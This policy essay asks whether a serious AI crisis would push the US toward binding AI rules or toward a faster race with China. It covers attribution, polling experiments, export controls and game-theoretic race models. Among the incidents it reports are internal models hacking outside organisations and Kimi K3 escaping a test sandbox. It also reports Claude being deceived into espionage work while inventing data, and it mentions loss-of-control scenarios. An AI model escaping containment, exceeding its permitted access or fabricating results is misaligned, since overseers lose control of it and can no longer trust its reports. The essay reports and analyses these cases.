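# Whether an AI Crisis Would Bring Regulation or Acceleration amid US–China Rivalry

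## What the question means and where the rivalry stands

Some people in AI policy think a serious AI disaster would lead the American public to demand binding rules on AI developers. Others think it would start a national-security race with China, and that the US government would then want those developers to move faster.

The question builds on an older argument about whether the United States can regulate AI at all without falling behind China. *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), a conversation between a foreign-policy analyst and a former Pentagon policy chief, presents this as a dilemma. Business leaders warn that the country will fall behind unless it lifts regulation quickly, while others warn that unrestrained AI development would do severe damage at home. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026),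 a report from a left-leaning think tank that favours talks on pacing, says that by September 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, endorsed the letter, but neither formally paused. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea of a pause on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

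Bessent's objection depends on a prediction about China. The letter's signatories, who asked for an international effort, also treated China's conduct as important. Neither side could know how a disaster would change the calculation.

### An AI crisis and four possible responses

An AI crisis is an incident that AI causes or enables and that is serious enough to dominate national politics for weeks. This includes attacks by people who use AI as a tool, as well as incidents in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes. A damaging failure that drops out of the news after four days does not qualify. Nor does the launch of an impressive Chinese model, which may alarm Washington without harming anyone. Perhaps the closest example so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a site where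 developers share AI models.

A government facing such a crisis can respond in four broad ways. Restraint means binding rules that limit how a country's own developers build or release frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An example is a law against releasing a model before an outside body has tested it. Acceleration means government action to speed up domestic AI development through money, priority access to resources such as electricity, or the removal of rules. A foreign-targeted restriction limits a rival's technology, or the rival's access to one's own, without limiting domestic development. Security control means government power, justified by national security, over who may see, use or release a domestic model.

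Security control is the least familiar of these, and the United States used it in June 2026. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the company understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts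 Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

An American frontier model was therefore unavailable in the American market for eighteen days, as it might have been under a strict safety rule. This still was not restraint in the sense above, because the order bound one company, concerned access by foreigners, and set no general standard that other developers could follow. Anthropic, which had an obvious commercial interest, objected on much the same ground, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in statute.

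The distinction matters for judging the two predictions because security controls can be part of a race. A government trying to outrun China also has reason to keep its best models out of Chinese hands. Anyone who counts each blocked model as "regulation" will therefore conclude too easily that a crisis brings rules.

A hypothetical case shows how the responses combine. Suppose attackers use an AI model to find weaknesses in the power grid's control systems, and black out several American states for a week in January. (The grid is a plausible target. Kahl notes that China has reportedly already planted malware in much American critical infrastructure, probably for use in a war.) Investigators report that the attackers ran a Chinese model. The Commerce Department adds the model's developer to the Entity List of foreign organisations that may receive controlled American goods and technology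 only under licence. Congress requires American companies' new models to pass an outside test of hacking ability before release. The same bill gives the companies billions of dollars for defensive AI and moves their data centres up the queue for electricity. The White House limits the most capable American hacking models to approved users.

This package combines all four responses. Some parts work against each other, since the testing rule delays one release and the money brings the next one forward. Whether American development ends up slower or faster depends on how strong each measure is and how long it lasts. A crisis could therefore bring both regulation and acceleration, but the two camps still disagree about whether the package would include rules that slow American developers down.

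### How close the rivals are

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, until the model performs well. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access, which makes these models "closed". An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* explains that people can also build on such models. China has made open-weight models a centrepiece of its global AI strategy.

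What a government can do after an incident depends on this difference. The June directive worked because Anthropic could turn its models off, but nobody can turn off copies already on thousands of private machines. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore says that openly releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse.

In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best American closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the open-weight model's score on a common index of ability. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading closed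 model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows each day until the next open release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so on this measure China leads the United States in open-weight models by about three months.

Other measurements give a somewhat wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in the first months of 2026. The gap is wider for hacking ability alone. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as capable at hacking as closed models had been six to seven months earlier. AISI treats that interval as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to fix weaknesses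 before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

An attacker could still cause an AI crisis with a model six months behind the best. In a controlled test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

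All these figures compare models the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This could be true of American or Chinese companies, so the real lead might be longer or shorter than three months.

Even so, a gap measured in months gives Bessent's argument some force. If American companies stopped for half a year and Chinese companies kept up their present pace, the American lead in publicly available models could disappear. But Washington's own complaints about distillation suggest that the Chinese pace depends partly on American progress. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. It requires many outputs but no access to the original model's weights. After Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, White House officials publicly accused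 Chinese companies of distilling American models, and in September the administration issued a cybersecurity warning on the subject. If distillation accounts for much of China's progress, a slower American frontier would slow Chinese companies too, and a pause would reduce the American lead by less than Bessent implied. The size of that reduction depends on how much distillation contributes, which the accusations alone do not show.

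The American lead in hardware is much larger. Kahl estimated in late 2025 that the two countries were months apart in models but probably years apart in chips and computing power, and that the best Chinese-made chips were 60 to 70 percent as good as the 2022 chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States, against about 10 percent in China. Someone who thinks computing power will decide the contest can therefore believe that the United States has room for safety rules, while someone who looks at the scores of released models sees very little.

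Washington tries to preserve the hardware lead with export controls. It bans the sale of the most advanced American AI chips to China, but for years Chinese companies could rent the same chips remotely in data centres elsewhere. ABC News's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this on 16 November 2026. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences because the department sees a higher risk of diversion there. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and senators have proposed further tightening. However, President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary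 may have held back restrictions on one supplier of computing power to Chinese companies to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing.

### The rules already in force

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI, and its binding safety rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and will require independent audits from January 2028. These laws restrain developers only mildly, since they mainly require disclosure,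 reporting and inspection rather than a licence to build or release models.

In September 2026, Bullis counted dozens of AI bills in Congress, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Two drafts mix these aims. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override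 state laws. Such a law could count as restraint or acceleration, depending on whether the federal duties are stricter than the state ones they replace.

The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state AI laws to survive but think a federal standard is now possible. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

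Meanwhile, an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" for frontier models, but the administration has not published the framework. The Center for American Progress calls the result a secret, de facto licensing system, and points to the June action against Anthropic and to OpenAI's agreement to a controlled release of its GPT-5.6 model. The framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, although officials have considered acting against them and bills to restrict them are before Congress. American frontier models therefore face tighter federal limits in the United States than Chinese open-weight models do.

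## Who gets the blame: attributing an AI incident

The rules a crisis would tighten depend partly on whom Americans blame. If they blame a blackout on an American company's carelessness, the obvious remedy is to regulate American companies, but if they blame the Chinese government, sanctions and chip controls look more apt. Attribution means establishing and publicly stating who or what caused an incident. Governments have learned most of what they know about it from cyberattacks, and an AI crisis could well begin as one.

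### From evidence to accusation

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes between attributing an attack to the machine that launched it, to the person who operated that machine and to the party ultimately responsible. A log file may reveal the machine within hours. Identifying the responsible party also requires intelligence, history and geopolitical analysis, and some uncertainty usually remains.

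Private organisations often hold the technical evidence. The victim has its own records of the break-in and may hire a security firm to study them. If the attacker used a closed AI model, the developer has records too, because every request passed through its service. A developer has no such records when an attacker downloads its model and runs it privately. State incident-reporting laws require organisations to give officials some of this evidence within days.

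Intelligence agencies add intercepted messages, informants' reports and knowledge of a group's past operations. American analysts then state low, moderate or high confidence, based on the quality of the evidence. Even a high-confidence judgement can be wrong. The agencies often keep their proof secret. As Sukin and Hedgecock explain in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (2026), publishing it could draw attention to unrepaired security flaws or reveal how the victim detects intruders.

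Political leaders decide whether to accuse anyone in public. Egloff and Smeets, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, treat this decision as a trade-off in which the strength of the evidence is only one consideration. For years France generally declined to name the governments behind cyberattacks, but it then changed course, as Jalabert, Van Puyvelde and Maguire describe in *Calling Out Russia* (2025). *Re-ordering accountability* counts twenty accusations that governments made jointly between 2015 and 2025, with Chinese espionage and intrusions into infrastructure more prominent from 2023.

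The accused government controls the last step, and it usually denies the accusation. Three well-documented cases show roughly how long the whole process takes.

On 24 November 2014, hackers disabled computers at Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The FBI accused North Korea 25 days later, citing similarities to earlier North Korean malware. North Korea denied it and proposed a joint investigation, while some private researchers suspected a former employee. President Obama imposed sanctions on 2 January 2015, while this was still disputed. Prosecutors set out a detailed case only in September 2018, when they charged a North Korean programmer.

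Attributing the SolarWinds hack took longer. Spies had hidden malicious code in an update to the company's network software, which many federal agencies used. The operation became public on 13 December 2020, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Russia five days later. President Trump then played down the hack and suggested that China might be responsible. Federal agencies called it "likely Russian in origin" on 5 January, but the White House did not formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service until 15 April 2021, under a new president.

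In March 2021, Microsoft disclosed attacks on its Exchange email software and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group the same day. The American government and its allies did not formally blame China until 19 July, and China denied the accusation.

In all three cases somebody named a suspect within a month, but the US government took between 25 days and four and a half months to make a formal accusation. Because an AI crisis by definition dominates national politics for weeks, Congress and the president would probably have to choose a response while investigators were still working.

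### Whom people would blame in five kinds of incident

Suppose an American company's AI agent wipes the records of several hospitals by mistake. The public would probably be angry at the developer and the hospitals, and perhaps at officials who had set no rules. The developer would hold much of the evidence and have a reason to say the hospitals had misused the product. Companies could still argue that new rules would help China, even though China had no part in the incident.

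When a foreign state's spies misuse an American model, the public can blame the spies or the American company that supplied the model and failed to stop them. Politicians who already want tougher AI rules can focus on the company, while those who want a tougher line on the foreign state can focus on the spies.

More parties could be held responsible when a criminal gang attacks with a Chinese open-weight model. The gang may be in Ohio or Romania, and the model's developer may never have heard of it. Headlines could still easily blame "Chinese AI". Critics could blame the developer for releasing a dangerous model, Beijing for encouraging such releases, or Washington for leaving the model available to Americans.

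A deliberate attack by a foreign state directs most of the blame abroad. Americans would see AI as one more weapon and would mostly ask why their country's defences had failed. This is also the kind of incident most likely to produce a rally effect, a sudden rise in public support for a national leader after an international crisis.

If nobody knows where an incident came from, people can blame someone they already distrust, as many did in the dispute over the origin of COVID-19. But they do not always choose the most alarming description. *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism* (Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer, 2023), which analysed 21,238 observations from the United States, Britain and Israel, found that people tended not to apply the word "cyberterrorism" to attacks by hacker collectives or unknown actors. That label makes heavy-handed government powers easier to justify.

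Open-weight models make these cases harder to tell apart. Anyone who downloads one can retrain it, remove its safeguards and run it on rented American servers. Identifying the model used in an attack therefore reveals little about who the attacker was. A Russian intelligence service might even pick a Chinese model to mislead investigators.

Distillation makes it harder to say whose technology caused the harm. If a Chinese company trained its model on the outputs of an American one, some of the abilities behind an attack came from the United States. A China hawk could then blame the attack on Chinese theft, an advocate of regulation could reply that an American company had created a dangerous ability and failed to protect it, and both could be right. The Chinese model's style may also resemble the American model's, so investigators who had only the attacker's text or code might suspect the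 wrong developer.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

The best-known accusation so far concerns a foreign state's misuse of an American model. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic alleged that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It said it had detected the campaign in mid-September and then spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts and notifying victims and authorities.

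The operation was new in how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators had deceived Claude into treating the work as legitimate security testing. Claude sometimes overstated its findings or invented data, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic's evidence for this division of labour was mostly the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, which it judged too fast for human operators. It published almost no evidence for its accusation against China. Anthropic claimed "high confidence" in its shorter announcement, but its full account does not explain how it connected the accounts to China or to a government. The account also names no victims and omits the technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other security firms would need to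 check the claim. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold these details, including its customers' privacy and the victims' wishes, but without them outsiders could not verify who was responsible.

Several people in the security industry questioned Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender complained that it made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Dan Tentler, who runs another security company, doubted that attackers could get such obedient work from models that frustrated everybody else. Anthropic also had to correct the attack's speed in its announcement from thousands of requests per second to several. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied involvement. Tentler's objection is weaker now because AI models have become much better at hacking, as the break-ins disclosed in July 2026 showed, but that progress isn't evidence of who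 ran the 2025 campaign.

Politicians largely accepted the accusation but drew different lessons from it. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, warned that AI would "destroy us" unless the country made regulating it an immediate priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the leading companies, were manipulating Murphy in order to regulate open models out of existence. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify and stressed the danger from a foreign adversary. Anthropic itself called for stronger safeguards, more sharing of threat information, and wider use of AI in cyber defence. It also argued for continuing to develop such models because defenders needed the same abilities the spies had exploited.

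Murphy could have made much the same case for regulation if the attackers had been criminals, but Garbarino's emphasis depended on their being a foreign state. That claim was the weakest-documented part of the accusation, yet it mattered most to the security argument. Congress passed no frontier AI law in response, but the episode was far too small to test what a crisis would do, since it caused no known deaths or outages and soon left the front pages.

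Private accusations of this sort are likely to become more common. Anthropic's September 2026 publication on misuse covered more than thirty numbered groups.

### Kimi K3 in a security test

A smaller story followed on 6 August 2026, when the American firm Frontier Security said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot, had escaped from a "sandbox", an isolated environment that testers use to keep a model away from outside systems. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute developed the sandbox.

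Two weeks earlier, the same institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its tests measured whether a model that knows of a software flaw can build a complete attack that exploits it. Shen reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models. Evidently, a model can get out of a test without being among the best at hacking.

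It is less clear whether the escape was Moonshot's fault. Frontier Security thought that K3 lacked sufficient controls, but the sandbox also had a loophole, and Moonshot had built neither the sandbox nor the test. The behaviour was not limited to Chinese models either. The Straits Times article *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) mentioned similar breaches involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that the episode showed that escaping containment "isn't a distinctly American risk". This wider pattern is better evidence for testing and containment rules that apply to every developer than for US restrictions on Chinese AI, which a reader who saw only the headline might favour.

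### How certainty and suspicion change public support

Experiments on cyberattacks suggest how Americans might react to an uncertain accusation. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (Jardine, Porter and Shandler, 2024) asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of scenarios. In one, for example, intelligence sources might be 70 percent sure that China had attacked the United States, and in the other 40 percent sure that Britain had. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell. The public's threshold for supporting an economic, diplomatic or military response was about 60 percent certainty, but it varied with the suspect. Shandler said in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) that at 50 percent certainty, people were more inclined to retaliate against China than against Britain. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to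 Democrats.

So the same ambiguous evidence would probably do more political damage to China than to a friendly country. It might also do more damage to China than to an American developer, but the experiment did not test that comparison.

*Warring from the virtual to the real* (Kreps and Das, 2017) seems to contradict the finding about certainty. The study gave 2,000 people recruited online a scenario in which Russia was either "probably" or "almost certainly" responsible for an attack on American banks or nuclear plants. The choice of phrase made no appreciable difference to their responses. Kreps and Das suspected that people could not tell the two phrases apart, and the later result with percentages supports that explanation. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) also found that the certainty and timing of attribution had the largest effect on support for retaliation,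 ahead of the type of attack and the damage it did.

Deaths had a much bigger effect in the study by Kreps and Das. Support for airstrikes was about 32 points higher when the attack killed Americans, though the comparison is imperfect because the deadly attack involved nuclear meltdowns and the other involved stolen savings. Bipartisan agreement that Russia was responsible added about 6 points to support for sanctions, a retaliatory cyberattack or airstrikes. Washington might not reach such agreement over an AI incident. Leal and Musgrave (2022), in *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, found that Americans were already polarised over the threat from Russia in cyberspace.

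Between 76 and 90 percent of each political group in the Kreps and Das sample supported sanctions, and deaths did not change that support. This suggests that a president could restrict Chinese technology after an AI incident even if public feeling were too weak to support a military response. The public may still be cautious when an attack consists of spying. In *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, Sukin and Hedgecock found that Americans were sceptical of retaliating for the hack, even though politicians in both parties were calling for it.

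Support for military action against a state falls when a proxy carries out the attack. Sukin and Hedgecock gave 735 US Army cadets at West Point a scenario in which attackers harmed American soldiers in Somalia. When the attacker was Iran's army, 27 percent wanted a conventional military strike on Iran. When it was an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, only 7 percent did, although 71 percent of those who read this version thought the group's ties to Iran were strong. A criminal who downloads a Chinese model has a much weaker tie to Beijing, so such a crime should produce little demand for military action against China.

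More worryingly, 40.7 percent of the cadets in the same study crossed a threshold in their response to a cyberattack, for instance by answering with conventional weapons, compared with 5.0 percent after an armed attack. Some of this difference comes from the design, because cadets responding to a cyberattack had more ways to escalate. But when the sponsored group carried out the cyberattack, cadets escalated 54 percent of the time, compared with the 43 percent expected from random choices. Their preferred responses were still milder overall than those to armed attacks. Cadets are more hawkish than civilians, and the scenario did not involve China or AI.

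A denial can lower support for escalation even when it is barely credible. Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, told Americans that a country had sunk two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. In a sample of 954 people, a denial from Iran reduced support for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an admission. A denial from Qatar, which Americans distrust less, had an effect about 50% larger in a sample of 477. When a third group of 492 people also read about satellite images and other strong evidence against Iran, the effect of Iran's denial was less than a quarter as large as in the first sample and no longer statistically significant at the usual level.

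In an AI crisis, it would therefore matter whether the evidence was published. A Chinese denial would probably convince few people if the logs were public and several governments agreed on who was responsible, but it might persuade many to wait before assigning blame if the accusation rested on a short statement from one American company.

These experiments all concern retaliation, and there is less direct evidence on regulation. Snider and colleagues (2021) showed 1,022 Israelis simulated television news about cyberattacks and found greater support for strict cybersecurity rules, which they attributed to a heightened sense of threat. They did not test whether blaming a foreign government rather than a domestic company changed that support.

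### When the blame changes too late

In February 2021, a Florida sheriff announced that an intruder had tried to poison the water supply of the city of Oldsmar. Senator Marco Rubio said the same day that the case should be treated as a matter of national security. Two years later, a former city manager said it had been an employee's mistake. Shandler cites the case as an example of how even a minor cyber incident can create lasting fear before anyone knows what happened.

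A correction like this does not automatically undo the policy that preceded it. The government can drop some measures quickly, as it did when it lifted its order against Anthropic's models after eighteen days. Others are harder to drop because of the rules that govern them. The committee of federal agencies that runs the Entity List can add a foreign company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. A statute stays in force until Congress repeals it, unless it has an expiry date.

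Lobbying would probably widen the difference. An American developer blamed unfairly could sue, advertise and call on allies in Congress, while a Chinese developer would have few American politicians willing to speak for it. Mistaken restrictions may therefore last longer on Chinese technology than on American companies, even if investigators correct the blame equally quickly in both cases.

Fear of accusing the wrong party is one reason Washington has responded mildly to past cyberattacks, according to Kaminska (2021) in *Restraint Under Conditions of Uncertainty*. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020) presents a mathematical model in which a defender sees only a noisy signal of who attacked. But if the defender insists on too much certainty before responding, attackers have less to fear. And if one attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it, so the others can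 attack with less risk of being blamed. Russia and criminal gangs would therefore have more reason to launch a serious AI attack if Americans came to expect that China was behind any such attack, and using a downloaded Chinese model would help confirm that suspicion.

By October 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which gives them a way to compare accounts before either commits to an explanation. Thorbecke doubts that it would work under pressure, because Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

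## Why the same crisis can argue for restraint or for a race

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on what caused an incident, that would not settle how to respond. After the week-long blackout imagined earlier, one senator could conclude that no company should release such a model without outside tests, while another could conclude that China must not be the first to get a better one.

### The case for restraint

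People who expect a crisis to bring restraint assume that the danger threatens every country, that the public can now see it, and that rival governments have as much reason as their own to avoid it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) defend the first and last assumptions in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Their greatest worry is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They argue that China and the United States both have a vital interest in avoiding a race, because if one country built superintelligence and lost control of it, its rivals would suffer too.

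AI researchers call a limited disaster that alerts people to a larger danger a "warning shot." The safety researcher Paul Christiano predicts that such a "Chernobyl moment" would lead countries to cooperate and put safety ahead of speed. Tan (2025), who cites this prediction in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disagrees for reasons explained below.

The assumption of shared danger fits some incidents better than others. An AI system that escaped its developer and spread through networks on several continents would give both governments the same problem. But if a criminal gang used AI to black out Ohio, Beijing could treat it as an American failure. Americans might become much more afraid of AI while Chinese leaders did not.

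### The case for racing

To someone who favours a race, the blackout shows what China could do with a better model. On this view, a country that pauses will fall behind, which is worse than the danger from AI itself. President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Vice President Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". When campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence later that year, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the institute cited Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

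*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the most ambitious version of the argument the dominance doctrine. It holds that once AI can do most AI research, even a small lead grows by itself. The leading country can then use its AI to design weapons and defences that nobody can match, and force its rivals to stop. The doctrine assumes that the leader can control the AI it has built. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that a temporary lead could be "parlayed into a durable advantage". If they are right, a delay of a few months could have permanent effects.

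Aschenbrenner also thought a race could serve safety, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China stands by while the United States pulls ahead and the American government wants to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to do so.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes the claim that safety rules make a country lose the race. Abiri argues that the claim holds only if leads last, rules slow developers considerably, and a deregulated race makes the country safer. Against the first condition, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That is a good reason to doubt that speed brings lasting security, but it also supports Bessent's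 worry about a pause. On the second, Abiri relies partly on research into environmental regulation, which found that well-designed rules often cost industry little. This may also be true of a duty to report incidents or protect whistleblowers, but it is much less convincing for a rule that delays each new model by half a year.

### Security control alongside acceleration

A third group expects or wants the government both to control the best models more tightly and to speed up their development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb quickly and in secret. Aschenbrenner likewise wanted American laboratories to guard their models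 far more closely while they raced.

If the blackout shows that AI is a powerful weapon, officials will want more of it and want fewer people to have it.

Such a policy would deal with theft and misuse better than with a loss of control, since a secret laboratory can make mistakes too. Rendall and colleagues warn that secrecy also hinders public debate about the risks, and that a race hinders cooperation between the two countries on safety research.

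### A worked example

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how one crisis could support either restraint or racing. Two rival countries each choose whether to race. Each country that races adds a danger h for both countries, and a country left behind suffers an extra loss d. If neither races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 − h and the other gets 1 − h − d. If both race, each gets 2 − 2h.

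| h | d | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race | A country's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Race |
| 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Hold back |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Do what the rival does |

When h is 0.5 and d is 0, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 3.5 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0.5 if the rival races. So both countries race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

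Raising h to 1.5 reverses the choice. A country now does better by holding back even if its rival races, because joining the race would add more danger than the gain in position is worth.

If d then rises to 1, each country does best by matching the other. Holding back is better against a rival that holds back (3 rather than 2.5), but racing is better against a rival that races (−1 rather than −1.5). Each government might prefer that neither raced and still race because it expects the other to.

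In general, a country does better by racing against a rival that holds back only if h is below 1, and against a rival that races only if h is below 1 + d. A crisis can raise either number or both. The blackout might convince governments that AI is more dangerous than they thought, which would raise h. It might also convince them that a country without the best AI cannot defend its power grid, which would raise d.

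With h at 1.5 and d at 1, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that its rival will too. With d at 3, it would need to be about 83 percent sure. So a frightening incident can make both sides want an agreement more but also demand better proof that the other side is keeping it.

Bessent's position and that of the AI company employees who asked for an international slowdown both make sense in the third row of the table. If that row applies, the two sides disagree only about what China would do.

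If officials believed that security controls on the best models had made racing much safer, their estimate of h might fall back below 1, and racing would again look like the better choice.

The game simplifies the situation in several ways. Governments act on the payoffs they perceive, and two governments can interpret the same incident differently. Neither country is a single decision-maker. A developer may profit from a race that harms its country, and a president may care more about winning the next election than about the country's long-term interests. The countries also start from different positions, since the United States is ahead in models and further ahead in chips. And governments can choose a middle course between a full race and holding back, such as compulsory testing that delays developers by three weeks.

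### What published models add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the best-known early model of an AI race in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each competitor chooses how much safety to build in, and more safety means slower progress. The winner's choice determines the risk of disaster. The model also includes "enmity", or how much a competitor minds a rival's safe victory. At full enmity, competitors consider a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster, so they have a strong reason to skimp on safety.

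Roussel and colleagues instead allow a disaster to be much worse than defeat. Countries in their model choose between a pause and a race that carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They find the same three situations as in the table above. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that a country should join a rival's pause if a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. It should pause while its rival races only if a catastrophe would be more than about 8.9 times as bad. In the wide range between those figures, a country should pause only if it trusts its rival to pause too.

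Their model also allows for unequal countries, which adds a fourth situation in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the country behind sees a chance to overtake and races. Americans who worry about a pause often have something like this in mind.

Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is easier to sustain when countries are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence. A crisis that revealed startling AI abilities could reduce that doubt and so encourage a race, even while it made people more afraid.

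They conclude that a moratorium may be closer to countries' self-interest than most people assume, because governments increasingly recognise the danger. But their examples of government action date from 2023 and 2024, such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the founding of national safety institutes. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

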